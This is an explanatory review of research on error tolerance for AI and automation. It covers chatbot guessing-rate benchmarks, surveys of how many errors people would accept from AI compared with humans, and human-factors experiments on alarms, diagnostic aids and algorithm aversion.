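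The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. They cover fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the models have to write an answer instead of choosing one from a list. (A model is the trained program behind a chatbot.) Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula for what the firm calls the hallucination rate, which is really a guessing rate:

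*guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)*

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

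The 59 per cent figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is its share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all the questions. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11 per cent of the rest, or about 5 per cent of all the questions. The firm also publishes a net score, in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes it possible to work out approximate figures for Claude Opus 5.5.

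| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives more right answers than either Gemini model, but also more wrong ones. Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, Carbon is best. Argon is better than Carbon only when a wrong answer does about four times as much harm, which is plausible for a question about a child's dose of paracetamol but not for one about a film star's name.

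These percentages don't measure how often the models make errors in everyday use. When Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy for the models, so the remaining ones are harder than most of what people ask. By the firm's formula, the librarians in Hernon and McClure's study had a guessing rate of about 64 per cent, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's. The librarians were asked different questions, so the comparison doesn't show who is better, but it does suggest that reference librarians don't always say so when they don't know an answer.

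A user who thinks of all these chatbots as encyclopaedias will expect much the same from each, and will be badly wrong about at least some of them. Experience with a particular product helps, but it goes out of date. Artificial Analysis (2026) found, on an earlier version of the test, that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Google replaced Argon in the Gemini app with a new model, Gemini 4 Neon, in November 2026. People who had learned that the app seldom guessed had learned this from using Argon, and they could not tell from the app's name that the model had changed.

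## Surveys that ask how many errors people would accept

Users seldom know how often an AI system is wrong, but they can say how many errors they would accept. Researchers have surveyed householders, doctors, hospital staff and random samples of the German and Swedish public on this. Most of the surveys compared AI with people, or one use of AI with another. The answers depend a great deal on how errors are counted in the question.

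### Weighing misses against false alarms

Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, designed a questionnaire that developers can use to find out whether a system will be accurate enough before they build it. It describes a product, such as a monitor that identifies which household appliance is running, and gives counts of its correct and incorrect reports. For example, someone uses a clothes dryer 10 times in three months. The monitor correctly reports the dryer 8 times and names a different appliance twice. On 2 other occasions, it reports the dryer when another appliance is running. People then rate on a 7-point scale how likely they would be to find this accuracy acceptable.

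In this example, precision and recall are both 0.8. Each product comes with 16 such scenarios, which combine four levels of precision (*P*) with four levels of recall (*R*), from 0.5 to 1. Kay and colleagues use the ratings to estimate how much weight people give to each, in a combined score:

*M = P^α × R^(1−α)*

The weight α runs from 0 to 1. At 0, people care only about recall, so only misses count against the system. At 1, they care only about precision, so only false alarms count. At 0.5, they care equally about both. The score predicted the ratings fairly well. When the score rose by 0.01, the odds that a person would find the system acceptable typically rose by about 20 per cent.

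The fifty people in the first study rated products that included two intruder alarms, described identically except that one texted the owner when a stranger entered and the other called the police. The α was about 0.36 for the text alarm and about 0.53 for the police alarm.

Suppose the maker of these alarms can choose between two detectors, and strangers enter 30 times. For the text alarm, detector A scores 0.9^0.36 × 0.6^0.64, or 0.69. The same formula gives the other scores.

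| | Precision | Recall | Strangers detected | False alarms | Score, text alarm | Score, police alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 18 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Detector B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 27 | 18 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Detector B is clearly better for the text alarm, because it catches 50% more strangers and a false alarm only makes the owner glance at the phone. Detector A is slightly better for the police alarm, because few people want to explain themselves to the police 18 times. The alarm is the same kind of tool in both versions and only the trouble caused by a false alarm changes, so the tool category can't explain the reversal.

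The reversal is uncertain because it requires α to be above 0.5 for the police alarm, which has a probability of 81 per cent under the model. The estimate of 0.36 for the text alarm is also rough. It pools two groups of about 25 people, with estimates of 0.42 for those who rated it alongside the police alarm and 0.30 for those who rated it alongside two other products. The difference between the two alarms is better supported, because it also appeared when the same people rated both.

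The kind of error a system makes may also affect how accurate it seems. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes an earlier test in which people thought a system that avoided misses was more accurate than one that avoided false alarms.

People may be harsher on imaginary products than on real ones. In a second study by Kay and colleagues, 22 people rated the rain forecasts of weather apps and websites they used, then rated one of these again at various other, imagined levels of accuracy. They rated real forecasts higher than imaginary ones of the same accuracy, and differences in accuracy mattered less for the real ones. However, nobody told them the accuracy of the real forecasts, so they may have overestimated it. People who could not tolerate an app's mistakes had probably already deleted it, so they would not have rated it.

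### Errors people expect and errors they accept

In a German survey reported in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) asked a representative sample of 3,086 people how many errors they expected and, separately, how many they would accept. For the German credit agency Schufa, they asked how many of 100 insolvent people it mistakenly rates as solvent, and how many such mistakes would be acceptable at most. They asked the same two questions about solvent people whom it rates as insolvent. They also asked about predictions of whether applicants suit a job, whether offenders will reoffend and whether insured people live healthily.

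On average, people expected 20 to 30 errors in 100 but would accept only 5 to 7, so they thought these systems were already making about four times as many errors as they should. Those who expected more errors also tended to accept more (correlations of 0.27 to 0.43). Perhaps people adjust their standards to what they think is possible, but some may just tend to guess large numbers.

The study's title fits its results for the reoffending algorithm better than its results for credit scoring. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people's estimates for the reoffending algorithm implied an average accuracy of 0.75, while its actual accuracy was 0.68. For credit scoring, the estimates implied an average of 0.80, and the actual accuracy was 0.81, although many individuals' estimates were far too high or too low.

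A limit that sounds strict, such as 6 errors in 100, can still permit a lot of harm. Rebitschek and colleagues calculated what people's average limits would mean for 1,000 consumers, of whom about 21 default in a year. The credit score would correctly flag 20 defaulters, but also 58 of the 979 people who repay their debts, so about three-quarters of the flagged people would be creditworthy. Someone who accepts 6 errors in 100 might object to that proportion, even though both figures describe the same system.

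### Machines compared with human experts

After the credit questions, half of the German sample answered questions about algorithms and the other half about human experts, such as a personnel manager. Rebitschek and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two groups in the errors they expected or accepted. People were slightly less willing to accept errors from an algorithm that selected job applicants than from a human expert. Participants over 29 accepted 1 or 2 more errors per 100 from experts than from algorithms, whereas younger participants accepted about 4 more per 100 from algorithms.

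A small Danish survey found a much clearer double standard. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) describe how a Copenhagen hospital introduced an AI system that diagnosed knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. The system misdiagnosed its first patient, and the team was surprised at how sceptical this made them. At a morning conference, they asked colleagues in the radiology department how often human readers may make mistakes in this task, and then how often AI may. The 44 people who answered gave an average of 11.3 per cent for humans and 6.8 per cent for AI.

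Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for each question. The team excluded one person who would have accepted 30 per cent from humans and 80 per cent from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7 per cent for humans and 8.4 per cent for AI, and so narrow the gap.

In earlier research, human readers disagreed with experts about knee osteoarthritis in 10 to 14 per cent of cases, and the AI system did so in 13 per cent. The staff's limits would therefore rule out the AI system but make the human readers borderline, although the two performed about equally well.

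The Danish and German results may differ because of how the questions were asked. The Danish staff answered about humans and AI one after the other, which made comparison hard to avoid, while each German respondent answered about only one. People may believe that machines should do better than humans without having a different number of acceptable errors in mind for each. The Danish staff also worked with the people whose errors they were asked about. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that human co-workers have built up goodwill, while AI, "the asocial guy in the room", has not.

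Thomson Reuters' *Addressing top AI concerns* describes a survey in which 91 per cent of professionals said that AI should meet a higher standard of accuracy than humans, and 41 per cent wanted outputs to be completely accurate before anyone used them without review. The second answer is as much about verification as tolerance, since it leaves room for errors that a reviewer would catch. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants, and its *Future of Professionals Report 2025* (2025) drew on 2,275 people worldwide.

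### Medical AI and the human benchmark

Swedish researchers told people how well humans do a task before asking how many errors they would accept from AI. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, posted a questionnaire in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public. Forty-five per cent of the physicians and 31 per cent of the others replied. The questionnaire described three tasks: assessing patients with chest pain, assessing patients with a sore throat, and detecting heart attacks on an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). For each task, people gave the largest number of cases they would accept an AI missing or referring unnecessarily.

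These are the results for chest pain.

| | Missed, per 100 emergencies | Referred unnecessarily, per 100 patients who did not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's performance, as described | 16 | 66 |
| Physicians' limit for AI | 5 | 50 |
| Public's limit for AI | 0 | 50 |

Both groups also wanted AI to do better than humans in the other two tasks, but nobody said how many errors they would accept from a nurse. Someone who learns that a nurse misses 16 emergencies in 100 may well want a better nurse too. The results show that people want AI to improve on current care, but not that they tolerate fewer errors from a machine than from a person.

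A system could meet the public's demand for no missed emergencies by referring everybody. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson describes this approach as "Just make it say that everyone is sick". But the public also wanted a limit on unnecessary referrals, and meeting both demands is difficult. Physicians, who see what unnecessary tests involve, allowed a few misses.

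Physicians in the survey trusted chat-based AI about as much as the AI systems that often interpret ECGs, according to the University of Gothenburg. This is somewhat surprising, because an ECG system is close to an instrument and a chatbot is closer to an advisor. However, the comparison measured trust rather than the error rate physicians would accept, and few of them used chatbots for clinical decisions.

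### Screening patients or advising specialists

Surveys of medical specialists come closer to comparing an instrument with an advisor. In 2019, Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues surveyed 632 eye specialists, skin specialists, radiologists and radiation oncologists in Australia and New Zealand (*A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 2021). Sixty-four per cent said that AI that screens people for disease should perform better than the average specialist, and 80 per cent said the same of AI that supports a specialist's diagnosis.

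Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, put similar questions to 122 Australian dermatologists in 2024. If non-specialists were using the AI to screen for melanoma, a skin cancer, 38 per cent wanted it to be at least as good as the best dermatologist. If it were supporting a dermatologist's own diagnosis, 52 per cent wanted it to be that good, down from 63 per cent of the 97 dermatologists in the 2019 survey. With samples this small, the fall may be due to chance. Only about one in six of those invited replied in 2024, and response rates for the three specialist colleges in 2019 were between 5 and 20 per cent.

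The specialists set a higher standard for decision support than for screening, even though in decision support a specialist is there to catch the AI's mistakes. They may have had different alternatives in mind. A screening tool can be useful if it beats a non-specialist or gives people a check they would otherwise not get, but a dermatologist may see no point in consulting an advisor who is no better than they are. If this explanation is right, the difference in standards comes from the alternatives and not from the customs around instruments and advisors.

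An advisor can help even if it is no better than the person it advises. Suppose a dermatologist and an AI each miss 20 melanomas in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss the same melanoma in only 4 cases. The real number is probably higher, because some melanomas are hard for anyone to spot, and acting on every suspicion from either of them would produce more false alarms.

Clinicians may also have trouble recognising a better advisor. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, found that many people judged an AI's credibility by how often it agreed with clinicians. By that measure, an AI would lose credibility by correcting a clinician's mistake. People differed on how accurate an AI must be, and some wanted it to work "flawlessly". Researchers, by contrast, were suspicious of very high accuracy, and one said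 that really good results left them "filled with doom".

### Why people forgive a radiologist

For *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024), Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where an AI system was reading mammograms alongside two radiologists. The women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, because they felt it is human to make mistakes. Most expected healthcare technology not to make any. One said "It should be a hundred percent", and some asked why a hospital would introduce AI that fell short of that.

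This sounds like the high expectations in the perfect automation schema. The women also described AI as a tool and contrasted it with a person who can reason and imagine consequences. Two gave a reason that does not depend on such expectations. They said a radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, whereas an AI system could make the same mistake systematically.

Not all the women expected AI to be perfect. A few said that neither humans nor AI could always be right, and many would accept AI if it found more cancers than radiologists did. They also strongly preferred an unnecessary follow-up appointment to a missed cancer, which corresponds to a low α in the formula for acceptable accuracy.

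The interviewer asked the women whether it would be different if a doctor or an AI missed signs of cancer. Like the Danish questions, this invites a contrast between the two. The women also had unusually high trust in healthcare. Only 16 of the 63 invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common those reasons are.

Some women also held the radiologist responsible even for the AI's mistakes, because a tool cannot be accountable. Ploug (2021) similarly found, in a survey of the Danish public, that the feature of AI in healthcare that mattered most to respondents was that physicians kept ultimate responsibility for diagnosis and treatment.

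### Work, private life and the appeal of a chatbot

Outside medicine, researchers have mostly asked how much people care about accuracy, not how many errors they would accept. Besanson and Todeschini (2026) surveyed 300 English-speaking adults in September 2024 for *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*. Of the 170 who answered about both settings, 24.1 per cent called accurate AI tools "extremely important" at work, compared with 8.8 per cent in private life. When "very important" answers are included, the figures are 67.0 and 32.9 per cent.

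Mistakes at work and in private life have different consequences and draw complaints from different people, so stakes and blame could explain the whole gap. The same people may also use AI differently in the two settings, for instance to draft reports at work and to look things up at home. Besanson and Todeschini did not define "accurate", which could mean anything from free of errors to good enough to act on. Someone who calls accuracy "extremely important" might still accept 5 errors in 100.

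People who relied more on AI at work were less likely to hold it to a stricter standard there than in private life. They may have come to accept its errors, or they may rely on it because they were never very strict. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which is true.

People may accept errors from a tool because they like its other features. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) asked 173 Americans how strongly they agreed that they would prefer ChatGPT to Google for finding information, even if it sometimes gave incorrect or misleading answers. Participants rated three versions of this statement, which gave the reason as ChatGPT being easier to use, feeling more human-like, or being conversational. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the 113 people who used both services every day averaged about 3.5 for each version. The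 60 who used only Google every day averaged 2.4 for ease of use and 2.7 for the other two.

The statements combine a preference, a reason and a risk, so it is hard to know which part people agreed with, and their answers may not show a willingness to trade accuracy for company. "Sometimes" could mean one answer in five or one in five hundred. Daily users of both services also trusted ChatGPT more (4.3 against 3.5), so they may have expected fewer errors instead of tolerating more. Yazan and colleagues also suggest that people who use both can check ChatGPT's answers on Google. As in the example of the library's opening hours, an easy check makes it reasonable to accept a higher error rate.

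People can also reject AI for reasons unrelated to errors. In the study *Does improving diagnostic accuracy increase AI adoption?*, people chose between an AI tool and a saliva test for predicting disease. They chose the AI 46 per cent of the time, but only 29 per cent when it also used their consumer data. Privacy is a likely reason for the drop. If so, someone who calls an AI system "not acceptable" may have no complaint about its accuracy.

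### What differed between the conditions

None of these surveys varied the kind of tool people took the AI to be while keeping the stakes and the human benchmark the same, so they can't show that it affects how many errors people accept.

| Survey | Conditions compared | Tool category | Stakes | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues, alarms | Text message or police | Same | Different | None |
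| Rebitschek and colleagues | Algorithm or human expert | Machine or person | Same | None given |
| Lenskjold and colleagues | AI or human reader | Machine or person | Same | None given, but people answered about both |
| Arvidsson and colleagues | Three medical tasks | Not varied deliberately | Different | Given for each task |
| Scheetz and colleagues; Partridge and colleagues | Screening or decision support | Roughly instrument or advisor | Different | Specialists in both, but the likely alternative differed |
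| Viberg Johansson and colleagues | AI or radiologist | Machine or person | Same | Radiologist |
| Besanson and Todeschini | Work or private life | Unknown | Different | None |
| Yazan and colleagues | Three reasons to prefer ChatGPT to Google | Same | Not stated | None |

Researchers could easily adapt the method of Kay and colleagues. Everyone would see the same counts of misses and false alarms for the same task, but some would read that the tool was a "medical encyclopaedia", others that it was a "symptom meter" and the rest that it was a "health advisor".

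### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

People also want safer machines outside medicine. In studies in China and South Korea, Liu, Wang and Vincent found that people required self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. There are serious arguments both for and against requiring machines to be safer than humans.

The two Swedish women gave the best argument for a stricter standard. Suppose 100 hospitals each read 1,000 scans a year. Radiologists get 10 per cent wrong, but they make different mistakes from one another, so the total is about 10,000 errors every year. A single AI system used in every hospital gets 7 per cent wrong in a normal year, or 7,000 scans, but after a faulty update it gets 20 per cent wrong everywhere, or 20,000. A second opinion from another hospital would not help, because that hospital would use the same system.

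Even so, the AI would make fewer errors on average unless more than about one year in four was faulty. A health service could reasonably prefer the radiologists if 20,000 errors in one year did much more than twice the harm of 10,000, perhaps because hospitals could not correct them all. But a fault that affects every hospital may be easier to notice, and one repair fixes it everywhere. The risk of one fault causing errors everywhere is therefore a stronger reason to monitor a system and keep an independent check than to demand a particular average error rate.

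A stricter standard can also serve as a safety margin, because an AI system may do worse in an ordinary hospital than in the tests its makers report. The rules for shop scales similarly allow a scale in service twice the error allowed when an inspector first tests it. A hospital that can accept 10 per cent errors might therefore sensibly require no more than 5 per cent in testing, then relax the requirement once it has seen the system work on its own patients.

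The main argument against a stricter standard is that it can lead people to reject a system that is better than what they have. An AI that missed 10 of every 100 chest-pain emergencies and unnecessarily referred 55 of every 100 other patients would do better than the nurse in the Swedish survey on both measures, but it would not meet the limits set by either physicians or the public. Keeping the nurse would mean missing 6 more emergencies in every 100.

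A system may be worth having even when it is no more accurate than people. The introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* points out that modest accuracy can be useful if it reduces workload, saves resources or gives more people access to care. Lenskjold and colleagues make a similar point about the shortage of radiologists, and answer the question in their title with "not necessarily". If patients would otherwise wait three months for a reading, a rested specialist is the wrong benchmark for the AI.

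The options often include a person working with AI, as well as either alone. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, which argues against double standards, recommends comparing all three. It cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, in which people with AI outperformed people alone in 85 per cent of studies. On average, however, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. So an AI system could pass a test against unaided doctors and still be less accurate when a doctor can overrule it than when it works alone. Anyone who sets a tolerated error rate therefore has to say which arrangement it applies to.

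## Experiments in which people see the system fail

People who say in a survey that they would accept five errors in 100 may behave differently when they see a machine make one. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, give people imperfect aids and record what they do next. Most experiments vary how a machine fails or how often, and some compare a machine with a person. They don't compare a reference work, an instrument and an advisor that all make the same errors, although a study of a simulated spacecraft comes fairly close to comparing an instrument with an advisor.

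### How reliable an aid has to be

An aid that is wrong often enough is worse than no aid. Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated where that point lies from 16 studies that compared people working with an imperfect automated aid to people working without one. In every study, people could see the raw data for themselves and had reason to know that the aid could fail. Wickens and Dixon measured an aid's reliability as the share of all cases that it got right:

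*reliability = (true alarms + correct silences) ÷ all cases*

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) explains how the estimate works. Wickens and Dixon scored each of the 35 comparisons in the studies as 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. (A few got 2 or −2.) A straight line through these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 63 to 77 per cent). An aid that was wrong more than about 3 times in 10 was therefore more likely to do harm than good.

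The 70 per cent figure is shakier than that interval suggests. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which Wickens and Dixon had also used. Instead of scores, they used the size of each effect in standard deviations (*d*), and got this line:

*d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64*

It crosses zero at 65 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 per cent. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people do worse, and the crossing point could not be estimated without them. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

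The crossing point must also depend on how well people do alone. An aid that is right 80 per cent of the time could help someone who is right 60 per cent of the time, but would lower the accuracy of someone who is right 95 per cent of the time and follows it without thinking.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested aids on easy and difficult versions of the same task in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025). Thirty-six students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. In separate sessions, they had an aid that was right 82 per cent of the time, an aid that was right 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, or no aid. On difficult shapes, students were about 2 percentage points more accurate with the better aid than with the worse one. On easy shapes, which aid they had made almost no difference. Students answered more slowly with the worse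 aid than with no aid.

In a second experiment, another 36 students used the aids in random order. The better aid again made them more accurate on difficult shapes. With the worse aid, they were about as accurate as with no aid. So an aid far below the 70 per cent mark does not necessarily make people less accurate, at least when they can see the shape for themselves and ignore the suggestion.

In the first experiment, people made more mistakes when the better aid was wrong than when it was right, apparently because they trusted it. The worse aid's suggestions had no significant effect on their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were right less than half the time when the better aid misled them on difficult shapes, taking this as a sign of low effort. But relying too much on the aid would also produce such low scores, so the results may understate how badly a good aid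 can mislead people.

### Why false alarms and misses change different behaviour

People can form different habits with two equally reliable aids. After many false alarms, they respond to alarms slowly or ignore them. After many misses, they stop trusting the aid's silence and keep checking the gauge themselves. Alarm researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and taking no precautions during a silence "reliance". Because "reliance" usually covers acting on any output, "trust in silence" is a clearer term for the second habit.

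In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to follow a drifting target while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some students had no aid and some had a perfect one. The rest had an aid that was 60 per cent reliable. Its errors were either all false alarms or all misses, and the researchers told these students which kind to expect.

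| Over 80 trials | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 32 |
| Correct silences | 8 | 40 |
| Alarms that were true | 56% | 100% |
| Silences that were correct | 100% | 56% |
| Average time to report a failure after a true alarm | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |

The sensible way to use the aid that missed some failures is to act on every alarm at once and watch the gauge the rest of the time, which is roughly what students did. They responded to its alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds) and noticed 95 per cent of the failures it missed.

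The aid that gave false alarms was never wrong when it was silent, so students using it needed to check the gauge only when the alarm sounded. They apparently did check the alarms, since they took longer to report a failure than students with no aid, but they still accepted 35 per cent of the false ones. While the alarm was silent, they also did worse at the joystick task than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching the gauge when they did not need to. False alarms had damaged trust in both the alarms and the silences, whereas misses had damaged trust only in the silences.

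Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses. Someone who hears an alarm and finds nothing wrong knows at once that the aid was wrong, but may never find out about a miss. People may therefore decide after a few false alarms that the aid is generally bad. However, the aid with false alarms also sounded 72 times and the other 8 times, so the interruptions themselves may have hurt performance. Each group had only about eight students, and few people would buy an aid that sounded in four out of five normal trials.

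If people lose trust in a system because they see it fail, they may lose more trust in a chatbot that invents a citation than in one that leaves out a warning, since omissions are harder to spot. This could happen even when the missing warning does more harm.

### Why most alarms can be false

A fairly accurate alarm will be false most of the time if it looks for something rare. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test has 90 per cent sensitivity (another name for recall) and 90 per cent specificity (it correctly clears 90 per cent of those who don't have the disease). Among 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and the test detects 90 of them. It also gives a false alarm for 990 of the 9,900 healthy people. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are true, or about 8 per cent. The general formula is:

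*share of true alarms = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]*

Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. The same test gives quite different results as it changes.

| Prevalence | Test's reliability | Alarms that are true | Silences that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

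A doctor who screens healthy people might think a test is hopeless, while a specialist who sees only patients with symptoms might think the same test is excellent. They could disagree even if both saw the test as an instrument and would tolerate the same error rate.

*Humans and Automation* attributes much of people's neglect of automation to false alarms. It says these often happen because whoever set the balance between false alarms and misses did not consider how rare the condition was. A better-informed user would treat alarms and silences separately, because *p*, the expected error rate in the model of when a check is worth making, is 92 per cent after an alarm from this test but only about 0.1 per cent after a silence. Checking every alarm is probably worthwhile, but checking every silence makes sense only if a miss would be disastrous.

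An aid whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful. In a visual search experiment by St. John and Manes (2002), people did better with one aid than without it by more than a standard deviation, though only 23 per cent of its alerts were true. Across the studies that Rein and colleagues analysed, the share of alerts that were true did not reliably predict how much an aid helped. An aid may help just by narrowing down where people have to look.

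An alarm's measured reliability also depends on how many of the cases in which it correctly stayed silent are counted. Rein and colleagues asked whether a program that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft may come too close was accurate enough to show on the controllers' main radar display. When they counted all the pairs of aircraft in the data that the program had rightly ignored, its reliability was above 72 per cent, the top of their confidence interval for the crossing point. It fell below 39 per cent, the bottom of the interval, when they counted none of these pairs. A manufacturer could therefore make almost any alarm look reliable by including enough cases in which a problem was unlikely.

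### What operators check

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tracked what people checked instead of asking them, because people may exaggerate how carefully they check or not remember. In the experiment, 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded, ran the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but they had to click on each reading to see it, and it disappeared after 10 seconds. This gave the computer a record of every reading they opened.

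Bahner and colleagues turned this record into a verification score:

*verification score = relevant readings opened ÷ readings needed to check the diagnosis*

The aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly, and students opened 60 per cent of the relevant readings on average. On the fourteenth and last fault it gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair. Students who ordered the wrong repair had opened 49 per cent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while those who spotted the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 per cent.

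One in five of the students who ordered the wrong repair, only about three people, had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Clicks show which readings someone opened, but not whether they understood them or compared them with the diagnosis. Counting how often people open a chatbot's sources would have the same limitation.

All the students had been told that the aid could fail, but only half had seen it fail in training, when it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. In the main test, the aid missed the tenth fault, and 80 per cent of the students who had only been warned failed to notice in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen failures. When it missed the thirteenth fault, 22 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second failed to notice in time. For most of the students who had only been warned, experiencing one missed fault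 seems to have been more effective than the warning.

But seeing missed faults did not make students check diagnoses more carefully, and both groups were about equally likely to follow the wrong one. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), people who had been given wrong diagnoses in training did check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

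This experiment comes closest to comparing an instrument with an advisor, because the alarm works like an instrument and the diagnosis is a kind of advice. People seem able to expect different errors from an alarm and a diagnosis even when the same device gives both. But the two also do different jobs and fail in different ways, so the results don't show that people expected different errors because they saw one as an instrument and the other as advice. A student who saw the alarm fail learned nothing about the diagnoses, and may have been right to treat them as before.

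In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, distrust of the aid's alarms did spread to its silences. Perhaps people think alarms and silences come from one function and diagnoses from another. If so, a chatbot user who catches an invented citation might check every later citation but still copy doses without checking them.

### When people abandon an algorithm

Research on advisors has mostly tested whether people prefer advice from an algorithm or a human. According to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's tendency to distrust an algorithm's predictions even after seeing it outperform a human. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports in its background section that people stop using an algorithm after even small mistakes, and punish it more harshly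 than they would a human advisor. Because this research compares machines and people as advisors, it can't show how people would react to the same errors from an instrument.

Logg and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite result, "algorithm appreciation", in which people favour an algorithm's judgement over a human's. The two findings are compatible if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see one make a mistake. Differences between the experiments could also matter. Anthis and colleagues point to research in which reliance depended on whether the task seemed objective or subjective, and on whether people could overrule the algorithm. So a person could rely on an algorithm to estimate a distance but not to recommend a joke.

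Experiments that compare a machine with a human usually also compare people's expectations of each. Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, studied how the source of advice, its supposed expertise and its actual reliability affect whether operators use it. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) labelled the same advice as human or automated, and as coming from a novice or an expert. The "expert" label raises expectations without improving the advice, so this design helps separate a dislike of machines from disappointment when advice falls short of expectations.

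The difference matters because expectations seem to affect how much trust people lose after an error. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier research which found that when people expect a lot, their trust falls more steeply after a machine's failure than after a human's error. The questionnaire studies of the perfect automation schema instead linked the loss of trust to all-or-none thinking, which an "expert" label might also encourage.

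A failure can also affect how people treat the machine. Centeio Jorge and colleagues had 54 people twice play a game in which they and a virtual robot moved boxes out of a house. Some boxes were so heavy that the person and the robot had to carry them together. For half the players, the robot began to fail in the second game. These players trusted and liked it less, and became less dependable partners themselves. No one played with a human partner, so the experiment doesn't show whether players would have been more patient with a person.

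### How the size of an error matters

People might prefer human advice because they hope for a perfect answer. Chicago Booth describes experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), who found that the first unit of error bothers people most and each further unit bothers them less. People see a bigger difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 than between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

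Suppose the displeasure an error causes equals its square root. Forecaster A is always off by 4, which causes a displeasure of 2. Forecaster B is perfect half the time and off by 8 the other half, for an average displeasure of 0.5 × √8, or about 1.4. Both are off by 4 on average, but B causes less displeasure. In the experiments, when two models did equally well on average, people likewise preferred the one that was more often exactly or almost exactly right, although it also made more large errors.

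Dietvorst describes human forecasters as "a little worse on average, but they could do anything". In another experiment, people chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. When the outcome became harder to predict, more of them chose their own forecasts, even if they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They seem to have thought their own forecasts were more likely to be exactly right.

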